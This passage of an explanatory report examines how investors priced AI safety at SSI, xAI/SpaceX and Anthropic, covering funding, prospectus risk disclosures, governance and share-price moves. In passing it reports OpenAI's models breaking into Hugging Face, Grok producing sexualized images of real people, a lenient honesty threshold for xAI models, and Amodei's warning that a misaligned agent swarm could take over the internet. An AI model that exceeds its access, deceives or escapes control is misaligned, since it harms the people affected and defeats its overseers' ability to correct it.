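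Some investors were excited about a launch by SSI. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides holds shares in SSI, said on a podcast that its first model would come out that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, announced that he had access to what would be the year's most important new model. He did not name it, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that observers took it to be SSI's. The rumors were mostly about a new capability, a model that keeps learning after its training ends. SSI does not seem to have launched anything since.

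### xAI's money and its safety record

Musk's company raised far more. The table combines xAI's announcements with press reports of its valuation.

| Date | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | About $50 billion |
| July 2025 | $5 billion, plus $5 billion of debt | Not announced |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion |
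| February 2026 | None (SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares) | $250 billion |

xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's counterpart to a Delaware PBC. CNBC found in 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 9, 2024, the same month it raised its first $6 billion. Musk was at that time suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission. No report says that investors asked for the change, and xAI did not publicize it. Investors in the May round could have learned of it from the company's legal documents, and they invested anyway. But a benefit corporation's directors already have wide discretion over safety, so an investor could sensibly have ignored the change.

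In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety testing, days after Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network X. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission reckless, and Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both work for competitors, but anyone could easily check that the report was missing. xAI published a safety document for the model the following month.

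Musk has argued since he launched xAI that the safest AI is one that seeks the truth as hard as it can, because it would find humanity interesting and want to preserve it. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 was more conventional. It described filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and committed xAI to release only models that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it required that the model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty, which is a very lenient limit. xAI also supported a California AI safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI and Google opposed, according to CTech. Safe Superintelligence and xAI therefore differ more in how they release models than in what their founders say about the dangers of AI.

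Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to generate sexualized images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries began investigating. On January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors had probably committed most of the money before the scandal broke, but there are no reports that any of them withdrew.

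Devin Kim, a former engineer, later sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. He filed the suit three days before SpaceX listed. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says Kim had worried that Grok might incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when the article appeared.

### What SpaceX told the buyers of its shares

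SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI's chatbot, Grok, and xAI's legal problems. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX had warned in a draft prospectus that xAI might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery. SpaceX's prospectus, filed publicly on May 20, listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among the risks. It described them as features designed to give more candid and irreverent answers, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

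It also told investors about inquiries by Ireland's data protection regulator into Grok's use of personal data, including children's, and by the US Federal Trade Commission into how AI companies evaluate the safety of their chatbots, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) also reports warnings about the European Union's AI Act and new laws on frontier AI in California and New York.

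These passages treat unsafe output as a source of lawsuits, fines and lost markets. Investors could roughly estimate part of the cost. By December SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, some of it potentially connected to Grok's sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is 0.03 percent of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was expected to seek. Investors could reasonably conclude that xAI's safety record was a small problem for shareholders, though the reserve does not cover the sales xAI would lose if a large market shut it out.

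SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares at $135 each and began trading on June 12. Funds that track certain MSCI indexes had to buy the shares within 10 trading days, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), so many of the eventual owners did not choose the company. The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half the valuation implied by the offering price.

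Shareholders who dislike how xAI handles safety can do little except sell. Scott (2026) explains in *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses* that Musk kept majority control and that shareholders have limited legal rights. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, challenged what SpaceX's IPO filing left out about xAI. One of the group's complaints, described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, was about accounting, specifically whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value.

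### Investors who own several rivals

Some of the largest investors in AI have backed both companies, and their competitors too.

| Investor | Developers it has backed |
|---|---|
| Sequoia | SSI, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Nvidia | SSI, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SSI, xAI, OpenAI |
| Lightspeed | SSI, xAI, Anthropic |
| MGX | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Greenoaks | SSI, Anthropic |
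| Alphabet | SSI, Anthropic (and it builds its own models) |

An investor who chose developers for their safety would struggle to justify owning both SSI and xAI. Owning both makes more sense as a bet on the whole industry. If a fund puts $100 million into each of four developers, and three fail while the fourth grows 50-fold, the fund ends up with $5 billion, or 12.5 times its investment. It doesn't have to guess which company will win or whether the winner will be careful about safety.

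This doesn't prove that these investors are indifferent to safety. They may have put more money into the developers they consider safest, but the sizes of most of their stakes are confidential. Nvidia and Alphabet are also suppliers to AI developers, which gives them a reason to invest in many of them.

Owning several rivals should in theory make an investor less keen on a race between them. If Grok takes a customer from Claude, Sequoia gains on one stake and loses on another, but it would lose on all four if an accident at xAI led governments to restrict every developer. Such an investor therefore has a financial reason to press the least careful company to improve. There is no public sign that any such investor has done so, and Musk could refuse at SpaceX.

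OpenAI saw the overlap as a commercial threat. In October 2024, according to press reports, it asked the investors in its $6.6 billion round not to finance five other AI companies, including SSI, xAI and Anthropic. Nvidia took part in that round and has since invested in all three.

### Why the two valuations cannot be compared

SSI's valuation looks high or low next to xAI's depending on the measure. In early 2025 SSI was worth about two-thirds as much as xAI, although it had no revenue and xAI had a chatbot on sale and one of the world's largest AI data centers. That could reflect a safety premium. xAI's value then rose about fivefold, to $250 billion, while SSI's last reported valuation is still $32 billion, which looks like a penalty for caution.

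Much of the $200 billion increase in xAI's valuation was unrelated to how investors judged its work. About $33 billion came from absorbing X in March 2025, and at least $25 billion was new money from investors. The merger with SpaceX set the final price, and Musk controlled both companies. SSI's valuation may be unchanged partly because the company has not announced a new one.

The companies differ even more in their founders. Sutskever helped invent modern AI, and investors might have valued any company he ran at $32 billion, whatever its name. Musk built Tesla and SpaceX, and some of xAI's backers had already made fortunes with him. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Requires a Leap of Faith in AI, Musk and Mars* (2026) lists Musk in its headline among the things investors must trust. Each founder is paired with only one approach to safety, so the effect of safety on valuation can't be separated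 from the effect of the founder.

A fair comparison would need two developers that raised money at about the same time and differed only in their safety policies, with equally admired founders, similar revenue and computing power, and the same shareholder rights. A single company could come closer by asking investors for two bids, one with a binding promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment research and one without. The difference between the bids would show how much the promise changes what investors will pay. No frontier developer is known to have tried this.

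SpaceX's listing at least gives xAI's owners a share price that changes every day, but it is a blunt instrument. At the time of the merger xAI made up $250 billion of a combined $1.25 trillion. If news of a safety failure wiped out a tenth of xAI's value, SpaceX's shares would fall by only

0.10 × 250 / 1,250 = 2 percent

and news about a rocket or Musk himself could easily move them that much on the same day.

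## What Anthropic's prospectus told investors about safety and control

SpaceX had mainly warned investors that unsafe output from Grok could lead to lawsuits and close markets to the company. Anthropic gave similar warnings in its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, but it also told investors that its precautions could slow its growth and that public shareholders would have almost no say over them. Everyone who bought shares at the listing on November 19 formally accepted those terms.

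### Danger and delay as business risks

Anthropic wrote 69,800 words about risks, about 30 percent of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, counts nine risk factors about safety. Six deal with AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, models that act on their own, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

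Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an amended version, Anthropic added that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, that it would restrict the right capabilities, or that nobody would get around the restrictions. NPR takes this as an admission that Anthropic may lose control of its models.

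Chakravorti, a business dean at The Fletcher School, objects that the filing presents every harm only as a possible cost to Anthropic. The company warned that its own statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Although this focus on the company is normal in a prospectus, which exists to inform investors, it gave buyers only part of the case for safety spending. They could judge whether a precaution protects the company, but they got no estimate of the harm to everyone else, which shareholders have the least financial reason to prevent.

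In its most concrete disclosure, Anthropic said it had postponed the start of training on a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also cautioned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) describes what is probably the same delay as lasting at least six weeks, from November to January.

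Nobody has published an estimate of what the delay costs. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 20 percent. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, so getting that increase six weeks late would cost

0.20 × $67 billion × 6/52 ≈ $1.5 billion

The loss would be larger if a competitor used the six weeks to win customers for good.

The precaution against theft of model weights delayed work on Anthropic's next model, whereas refusing the Pentagon's terms and restricting Mythos in the spring did not. Investors who bought shares in November did so after Anthropic had told them about this delay. But stolen weights would also give a rival Anthropic's most valuable asset, so an owner who cared only about profit might have ordered the same delay. The November purchases are therefore weaker evidence of how investors view alignment research, which protects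 no comparable property.

Anthropic was less specific about putting its mission ahead of profit. On the cover of the filing, it pointed buyers to the three-way balance that public benefit corporation law requires of its directors. Mowshowitz headed one part of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had kept wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Buyers accepted that the board may give up profit for safety, but Anthropic did not promise anyone that it would give up any particular amount.

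### The accounts and the limits of insurance

Coverage of the accounts has not included a separate figure for safety research. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not to divide it by purpose, so the cost of alignment research would normally be included in that total. The 虎嗅 article puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at 48 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. That total does not show how much computing power went to safety. The estimate of 6 percent of research computing, from one week in July, remains the best figure investors have.

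If Anthropic halved its alignment budget, shareholders might not be able to tell from the accounts. That makes it hard for them to object to the budget or to ask for a bigger one.

Buyers also could not count on insurance to cover the worst losses. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion and Anthropic held a $1 billion policy, the insurer would pay a third of one percent. The remaining $299 billion would be more than twice the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand before the listing.

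Larger policies would be hard to sell. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there has never been a loss of this kind. They also rely on most customers having no claim in a given year, but an attack on the whole internet would hit a large share of them at once. Lower premiums can therefore reward safety work that prevents ordinary accidents, but insurance gives a developer little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

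### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The "general vote" in the table covers most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of three of the seven directors.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |
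| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Strategic investors | Yes | Generally none |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects the other four directors |

Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this is because issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent, and each founder also votes about 240 million Class A shares. Public shareholders decide the general vote only if no majority of the founders agrees, in which case the Class F vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

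Voting power therefore depends little on how much money a shareholder has invested. The founders own roughly 10 percent of the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Both hold Class N shares, as do the seven companies, including Google, that bought shares privately alongside the listing.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because public benefit corporation law leaves directors accountable only to stockholders. The trust was meant to widen that accountability when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who advised on the design, describes how the trust's power over the board would grow over time. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

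The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known for alignment research, so they would depend on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

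Trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but the notice requirement does not give her a veto. The founders also helped select the first trustees. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said this might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

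### If the trust wants to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model, the trustees want three more months of testing, and public shareholders want it on sale. The trustees would act through the four directors they elect, and could replace any who refused. Those four directors form a board majority, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

If the trust's four directors stayed united in favor of delay, public shareholders would have no vote that could stop them. Shareholders cannot win any of the other three board seats if the founders oppose them, and even with the founders on their side, the board would still vote four to three for delay. Shareholders with large enough stakes could sue, but a few months of extra testing would almost certainly pass the lenient legal test.

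An empty seat could change that result. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three. If the listed company has kept that rule, the trust has a majority only when all its seats are filled.

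It is also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust itself can stop company decisions. Frazier, however, found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such questions. At OpenAI, by contrast, the foundation's safety committee has written authority to halt a release.

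The difference matters because Anthropic can release a model in a day, while the trustees would need longer to replace a director and would first have to know that something was wrong. According to Toner, OpenAI's directors learned about the release of ChatGPT only afterwards. The two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both their seats, so they are the trustees' most likely source of early warning.

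### If founders and employees oppose the trust

The trust is in a much weaker position against the founders and staff together. NPR reports that Anthropic can dissolve it if all seven founders agree and a majority of shareholders with voting rights approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who also discussed the filing in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), imagines a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months. He argues that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

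Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. Both men count on employees' support, so dissolving the trust is probably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote. Outsiders had even less information before the listing. A writer called loops found no way in the old charter for shareholders to override the trust, and presumed that the mechanism was in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

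The founders' power to abolish the trustees can influence them even if the founders never use it. Trustees who wanted three months of testing, for example, may settle for two weeks. Employees could also threaten to resign, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and no class of shares protects a board against that.

Two features protect the trust. A single founder who sides with the trustees can block its dissolution, and the seven founders had strong views about safety when they left OpenAI. The power to dissolve the trust also belongs to people inside the company, so public shareholders cannot start the process, although their votes might help the founders finish it. Investors who want a faster release would have to persuade the founders, and their easiest argument would be the share price.

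Some people would consider the power to dissolve the trust a strength. A trust that nobody could dissolve might block a necessary precaution as easily as a reckless release. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that the OpenAI directors who removed Altman harmed investors and the mission they were supposed to guard, since Altman returned and the safety-minded directors lost their seats. Anthropic said its own fallback arrangements were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

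The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, while the trust would keep its majority of the board. The directors would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a shareholder majority would need more than one annual meeting to replace even the directors it elects.

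### The pledges, and $232 billion in employees' hands

Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83 they were worth

846.8 million × $83 ≈ $70 billion

All other shareholders pay for the fund by owning a smaller part of the company than they otherwise would. The $2 billion safety program in the earlier example would have to run for 35 years to cost as much. Buyers accepted the fund along with everything else in the prospectus, which shows they will tolerate a large, one-time gift when they know its size in advance. But the fund is not a measure of safety spending, because a gift to medical research would serve the public without making any model safer.

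The seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth or, in Lichtenberg's account, of their Anthropic equity. This costs other shareholders nothing, but it weakens the founders' personal interest in the share price. A founder with 240 million shares had about $20 billion at the offer price, and would have $4 billion after giving away four-fifths. A 10 percent fall in the price would then cost that founder $400 million instead of $2 billion. That is still a lot of money, and founders who plan to give their shares to charities they care about may want the price to stay high for the charities' sake. The gifts would not reduce the founders' control, since each keeps a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98 percent of their holdings.

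Employees may be under more pressure than the founders. NPR puts the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the staff $23 billion in total. Tallarita expects the price to react when Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, and thinks such stakes could influence how employees approach risk. Kreps worries that sudden wealth will raise "the temperature and egos" inside the company.

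This pressure would exist even if no outside investor complained. An engineer deciding whether a worrying test result justifies a delay also knows that the delay could lower the value of shares meant to fund a house deposit or a planned gift. Share ownership could also have the opposite effect, because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and someone who already has enough money to retire can afford to object or resign. Nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger.

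### What Anthropic would do alone

Six weeks before the filing, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
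- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise forbid it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. By Mowshowitz's reading, it also told investors in the prospectus that it would admit them even if other developers did not, but that any other measures would have to apply across the industry.

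Giving evaluators desks and passwords costs very little. A slowdown that bound every developer would cost more, but it would not put Anthropic behind its competitors. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading company might gain, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. An investor with no interest in safety could therefore have supported the proposal, though this doesn't make it insincere.

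The essay and the prospectus are less consistent on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz describes the same process, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors paid for a plan to reach recursive self-improvement quickly, despite the chief executive's call for caution.

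Anthropic went somewhat further after the listing. On November 30, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and announced a voluntary version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic is willing to accept alone is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if everyone had to wait.

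The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), found Anthropic's offer of 14-day pauses hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six pauses would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary pause is probably also too short to test investors' patience, since Anthropic can keep selling the model throughout.

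### Does the filing play down safety?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the filing listed among Anthropic's advantages a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". That phrase supports his view, because if it were always true, safety would never cost shareholders anything.

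Anthropic's public statements sound very different from its prospectus. Amodei wrote in September that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", and in November that it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Before ringing the opening bell on November 19, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that each system was safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. His promise to take as long as necessary is broader than anything Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, because it does not depend on what competitors do.

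Mowshowitz (2026) also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But Anthropic has been more willing to make sacrifices for safety than its prospectus suggests. It kept its two restrictions on military use, held back Mythos and delayed training.

Legal caution could explain much of the gap. A company that promises in a prospectus to sacrifice profit, and then doesn't, gives shareholders grounds to sue, while a speech is less likely to. The gap could also reflect what Anthropic and its bankers thought buyers wanted. If they had expected buyers to pay extra for costly precautions, they would have had good reason to describe those precautions at length. They instead presented safety as something that helps the business, which suggests they expected buyers to tolerate it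 at best. Either explanation could account for the cautious wording, so it is only slight evidence of what investors wanted.

### What the founders expected

The founders probably expected shareholders to pressure them. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes the founders' new company as a way of "insulating its leaders from market forces". Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which implies that other owners would be worse stewards. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) also expected the listing to put growing pressure on Anthropic's governance.

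However, no report describes a shareholder whose demands led to the Class F share, and Anthropic designed the trust by 2023, when its investors had publicly supported its experiments with governance. Founders also keep control for reasons unrelated to safety. Finance professor Jay Ritter counted 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 of them with more than one class of stock. Hardly any of these companies saw their product as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

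Ritter's figures may also explain why buyers accept the founders' control. Technology companies that listed since 1980 with several share classes outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. Strong companies can impose such terms more easily, so the structure may not have caused the difference. But a fund manager who knew that record could have accepted the founders' control without considering alignment.

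Suppliers have some leverage that shareholders lack, because their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company. The size of Anthropic's bills may matter more than these rights. Anthropic had promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The money from the listing could cover that, but during a long pause Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power without bringing in new revenue.

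The same protections will make investors' attitudes harder to observe. A shareholder who wants faster releases and knows that the founders will win every vote has little reason to submit a proposal, and can sell their shares instead. A quiet annual meeting could therefore mean that shareholders are content or that they see no point in objecting.

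## How the stock market received Anthropic

Public investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares or decline to buy any. They were first able to do so on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share. The price fell as low as $73.85 the following week and rose as high as $123.18 on December 3. If buyers were valuing the company much lower because of its safety commitments, those prices should show some sign of it.

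### The offer and its buyers

In early November, a sharp fall in technology shares had unsettled key investors, and Anthropic might have to accept less than its $1.5 trillion target, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*. Anthropic then offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but eventually increased both the number of shares and the price. Wheatley (2026) notes in *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%* that the final price beat expectations.

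The public offering sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83, raising $93.5 billion. Companies that bought shares privately alongside it paid another $26 billion. Some of the combined $119.5 billion went to co-founders who sold shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

News reports give two market values for Anthropic. The lower one, about $1.2 trillion on the second day, counts only shares that exist. The higher one, about $1.6 trillion, adds shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees. On the higher count, the offer price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. Scaling its third-quarter revenue up to a year gives about $67 billion, so buyers paid

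$1,500 billion / $67 billion ≈ 22 times annual revenue

Private investors had paid about 21 times sales in May. The prospectus later warned public buyers of delays and gave them almost no say, but they still paid about the same multiple. This is only weak evidence against a large penalty for safety, because growth prospects and market sentiment had also changed since May.

The known buyers had plenty of reasons to invest other than Anthropic's safety work, and there are no reports that any of them bought because of it. ARK, Cathie Wood's technology fund company, bought $90.8 million of shares. Individual investors traded about $772 million on the first day, the most for any debut since Vanda Research began tracking them in 2012, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The private buyers included Google, which is also Anthropic's customer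 and competitor.

### A discount for the mission?

Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who wrote the paper on Altman's removal that Fortune described in June, had given investors a reason to pay less. They call the danger from such guardians of a mission "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its corporate owner. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation left this problem unsolved, and the same argument would apply to Anthropic and its trust.

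A sensible discount for this risk could be quite small. Suppose buyers saw a 10 percent chance that the trustees would one day make a decision that destroyed a fifth of the company's value. They would take off

0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent, or about $1.70 a share

Anthropic's final offer price was $5 above the top of its range. That error in the bankers' estimate of demand was about three times the size of a $1.70 discount, so nobody could detect such a discount from the offer price.

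Analysts talked mostly about growth. In June, PitchBook had named governance as one of five things investors still needed to learn about. But after the listing, its analyst Harrison Rolfes told Reuters that the shares were not cheap and that the price already reflected most of the growth plan. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management recommended patience for much the same reason.

### The pension adviser that wanted a delay

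SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, objected to the listing on safety grounds. On October 21, it asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the listing. It made the same request to JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley. On November 10, it urged caution about the listing in a letter to prospective investors. Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* reports that the group had also asked Anthropic to wait because of safety concerns.

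So the group appears to have wanted more caution from Anthropic, whereas a shareholder impatient for new models would want less. This is consistent with the group's role advising large pension funds, which are often universal owners.

The group also cares about shareholders' rights. According to Bloomberg Government, it had warned investors about SpaceX because the company's governance made managers hard to hold to account. The same complaint would apply to Anthropic, but stronger voting rights would not necessarily make Anthropic safer. A pension fund that wants slower releases would benefit from those rights only if most other shareholders agreed. If most wanted faster releases, the founders' control would protect the fund's interests.

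The banks went ahead with the offer, which sold above its price range, so the warnings had no visible effect on demand. After the first day of trading, the group's executive director, Tejal Patel, said a fall in the share price was normal after such a prominent listing, but that investors did not know whether this stock would be unusually volatile.

### What moved the price

Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make each system safe. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just over $97, 13 percent below the opening price but 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The fall during the day is poor evidence that investors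 disliked the promise, because those who paid $111.50 could already have heard it.

The table sets the main price moves beside the explanations that news agencies and analysts gave at the time.

| Date | Share price | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | Excitement about the debut, quick profit-taking, a falling market |
| November 20 | About $87 during the day | Doubts about returns on AI spending, turmoil at Nvidia, possible obstacles to new data centers, Apple's plans for an AI agent |
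| Week of November 23 | Low of $73.85 | The wider fall in technology shares |
| November 30 | Closed at $106.45 | Amodei's plan for regulation, an expected cybersecurity announcement, optimistic analysts |
| December 3 | High of $123.18 | News about AI and cryptography |

Reporters cited safety among the reasons for a price move only on November 30, when the price rose. On November 20, the day that worried investors most, Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth told Reuters that he thought people were skeptical of the market and saw nothing inherently wrong with Anthropic or its management. Such explanations are partly guesswork, because reporters have to account for a price move within hours and tend to choose the most prominent news of the day.

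### How an event study would find a penalty

Financial economists have a more systematic method, the event study. They take a day on which a company released some news and compare the stock's return with the return they would have expected without it:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

The simplest prediction is that the stock would have moved like a market index, or like similar companies. A more careful one allows for the stock's usual sensitivity to the market:

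predicted return = α + β × market return

Here α is the stock's average daily drift, and β is the percentage it typically moves when the market moves 1 percent. Researchers normally estimate both from months of earlier trading. If investors penalize safety spending, abnormal returns should be negative on days when a company announces a costly precaution.

Anthropic's second trading day, November 20, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its shares were down about 10 percent when Reuters reported the following midday prices.

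| Compared with | Its change | Anthropic's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| AMD or Marvell (chips) | About −8% | About −2% |
| Nvidia or SpaceX | About −6% | About −4% |
| Meta | Nearly −3% | About −7% |
| Amazon or Microsoft | Less than 1% down | Between −9% and −10% |

Anthropic did slightly worse than the chipmakers and far worse than the cloud companies, and it is hard to say which group it resembles.

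Even an abnormal return of −10 percent would not be a penalty for safety, because none of the reported reasons for that day's fall involved a safety decision. Apple's planned agent would compete with Anthropic's products, which could explain why Anthropic's shares fell further than those of companies that sell chips to everyone. An event study can measure an unusual loss, but researchers still have to work out what caused it.

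The method also cannot detect a discount that existed from the start. Buyers knew about the trust and the founders' votes before the first trade, so the $83 price already reflected any discount for either.

### November 30: a delay, a pause and a 16 percent rise

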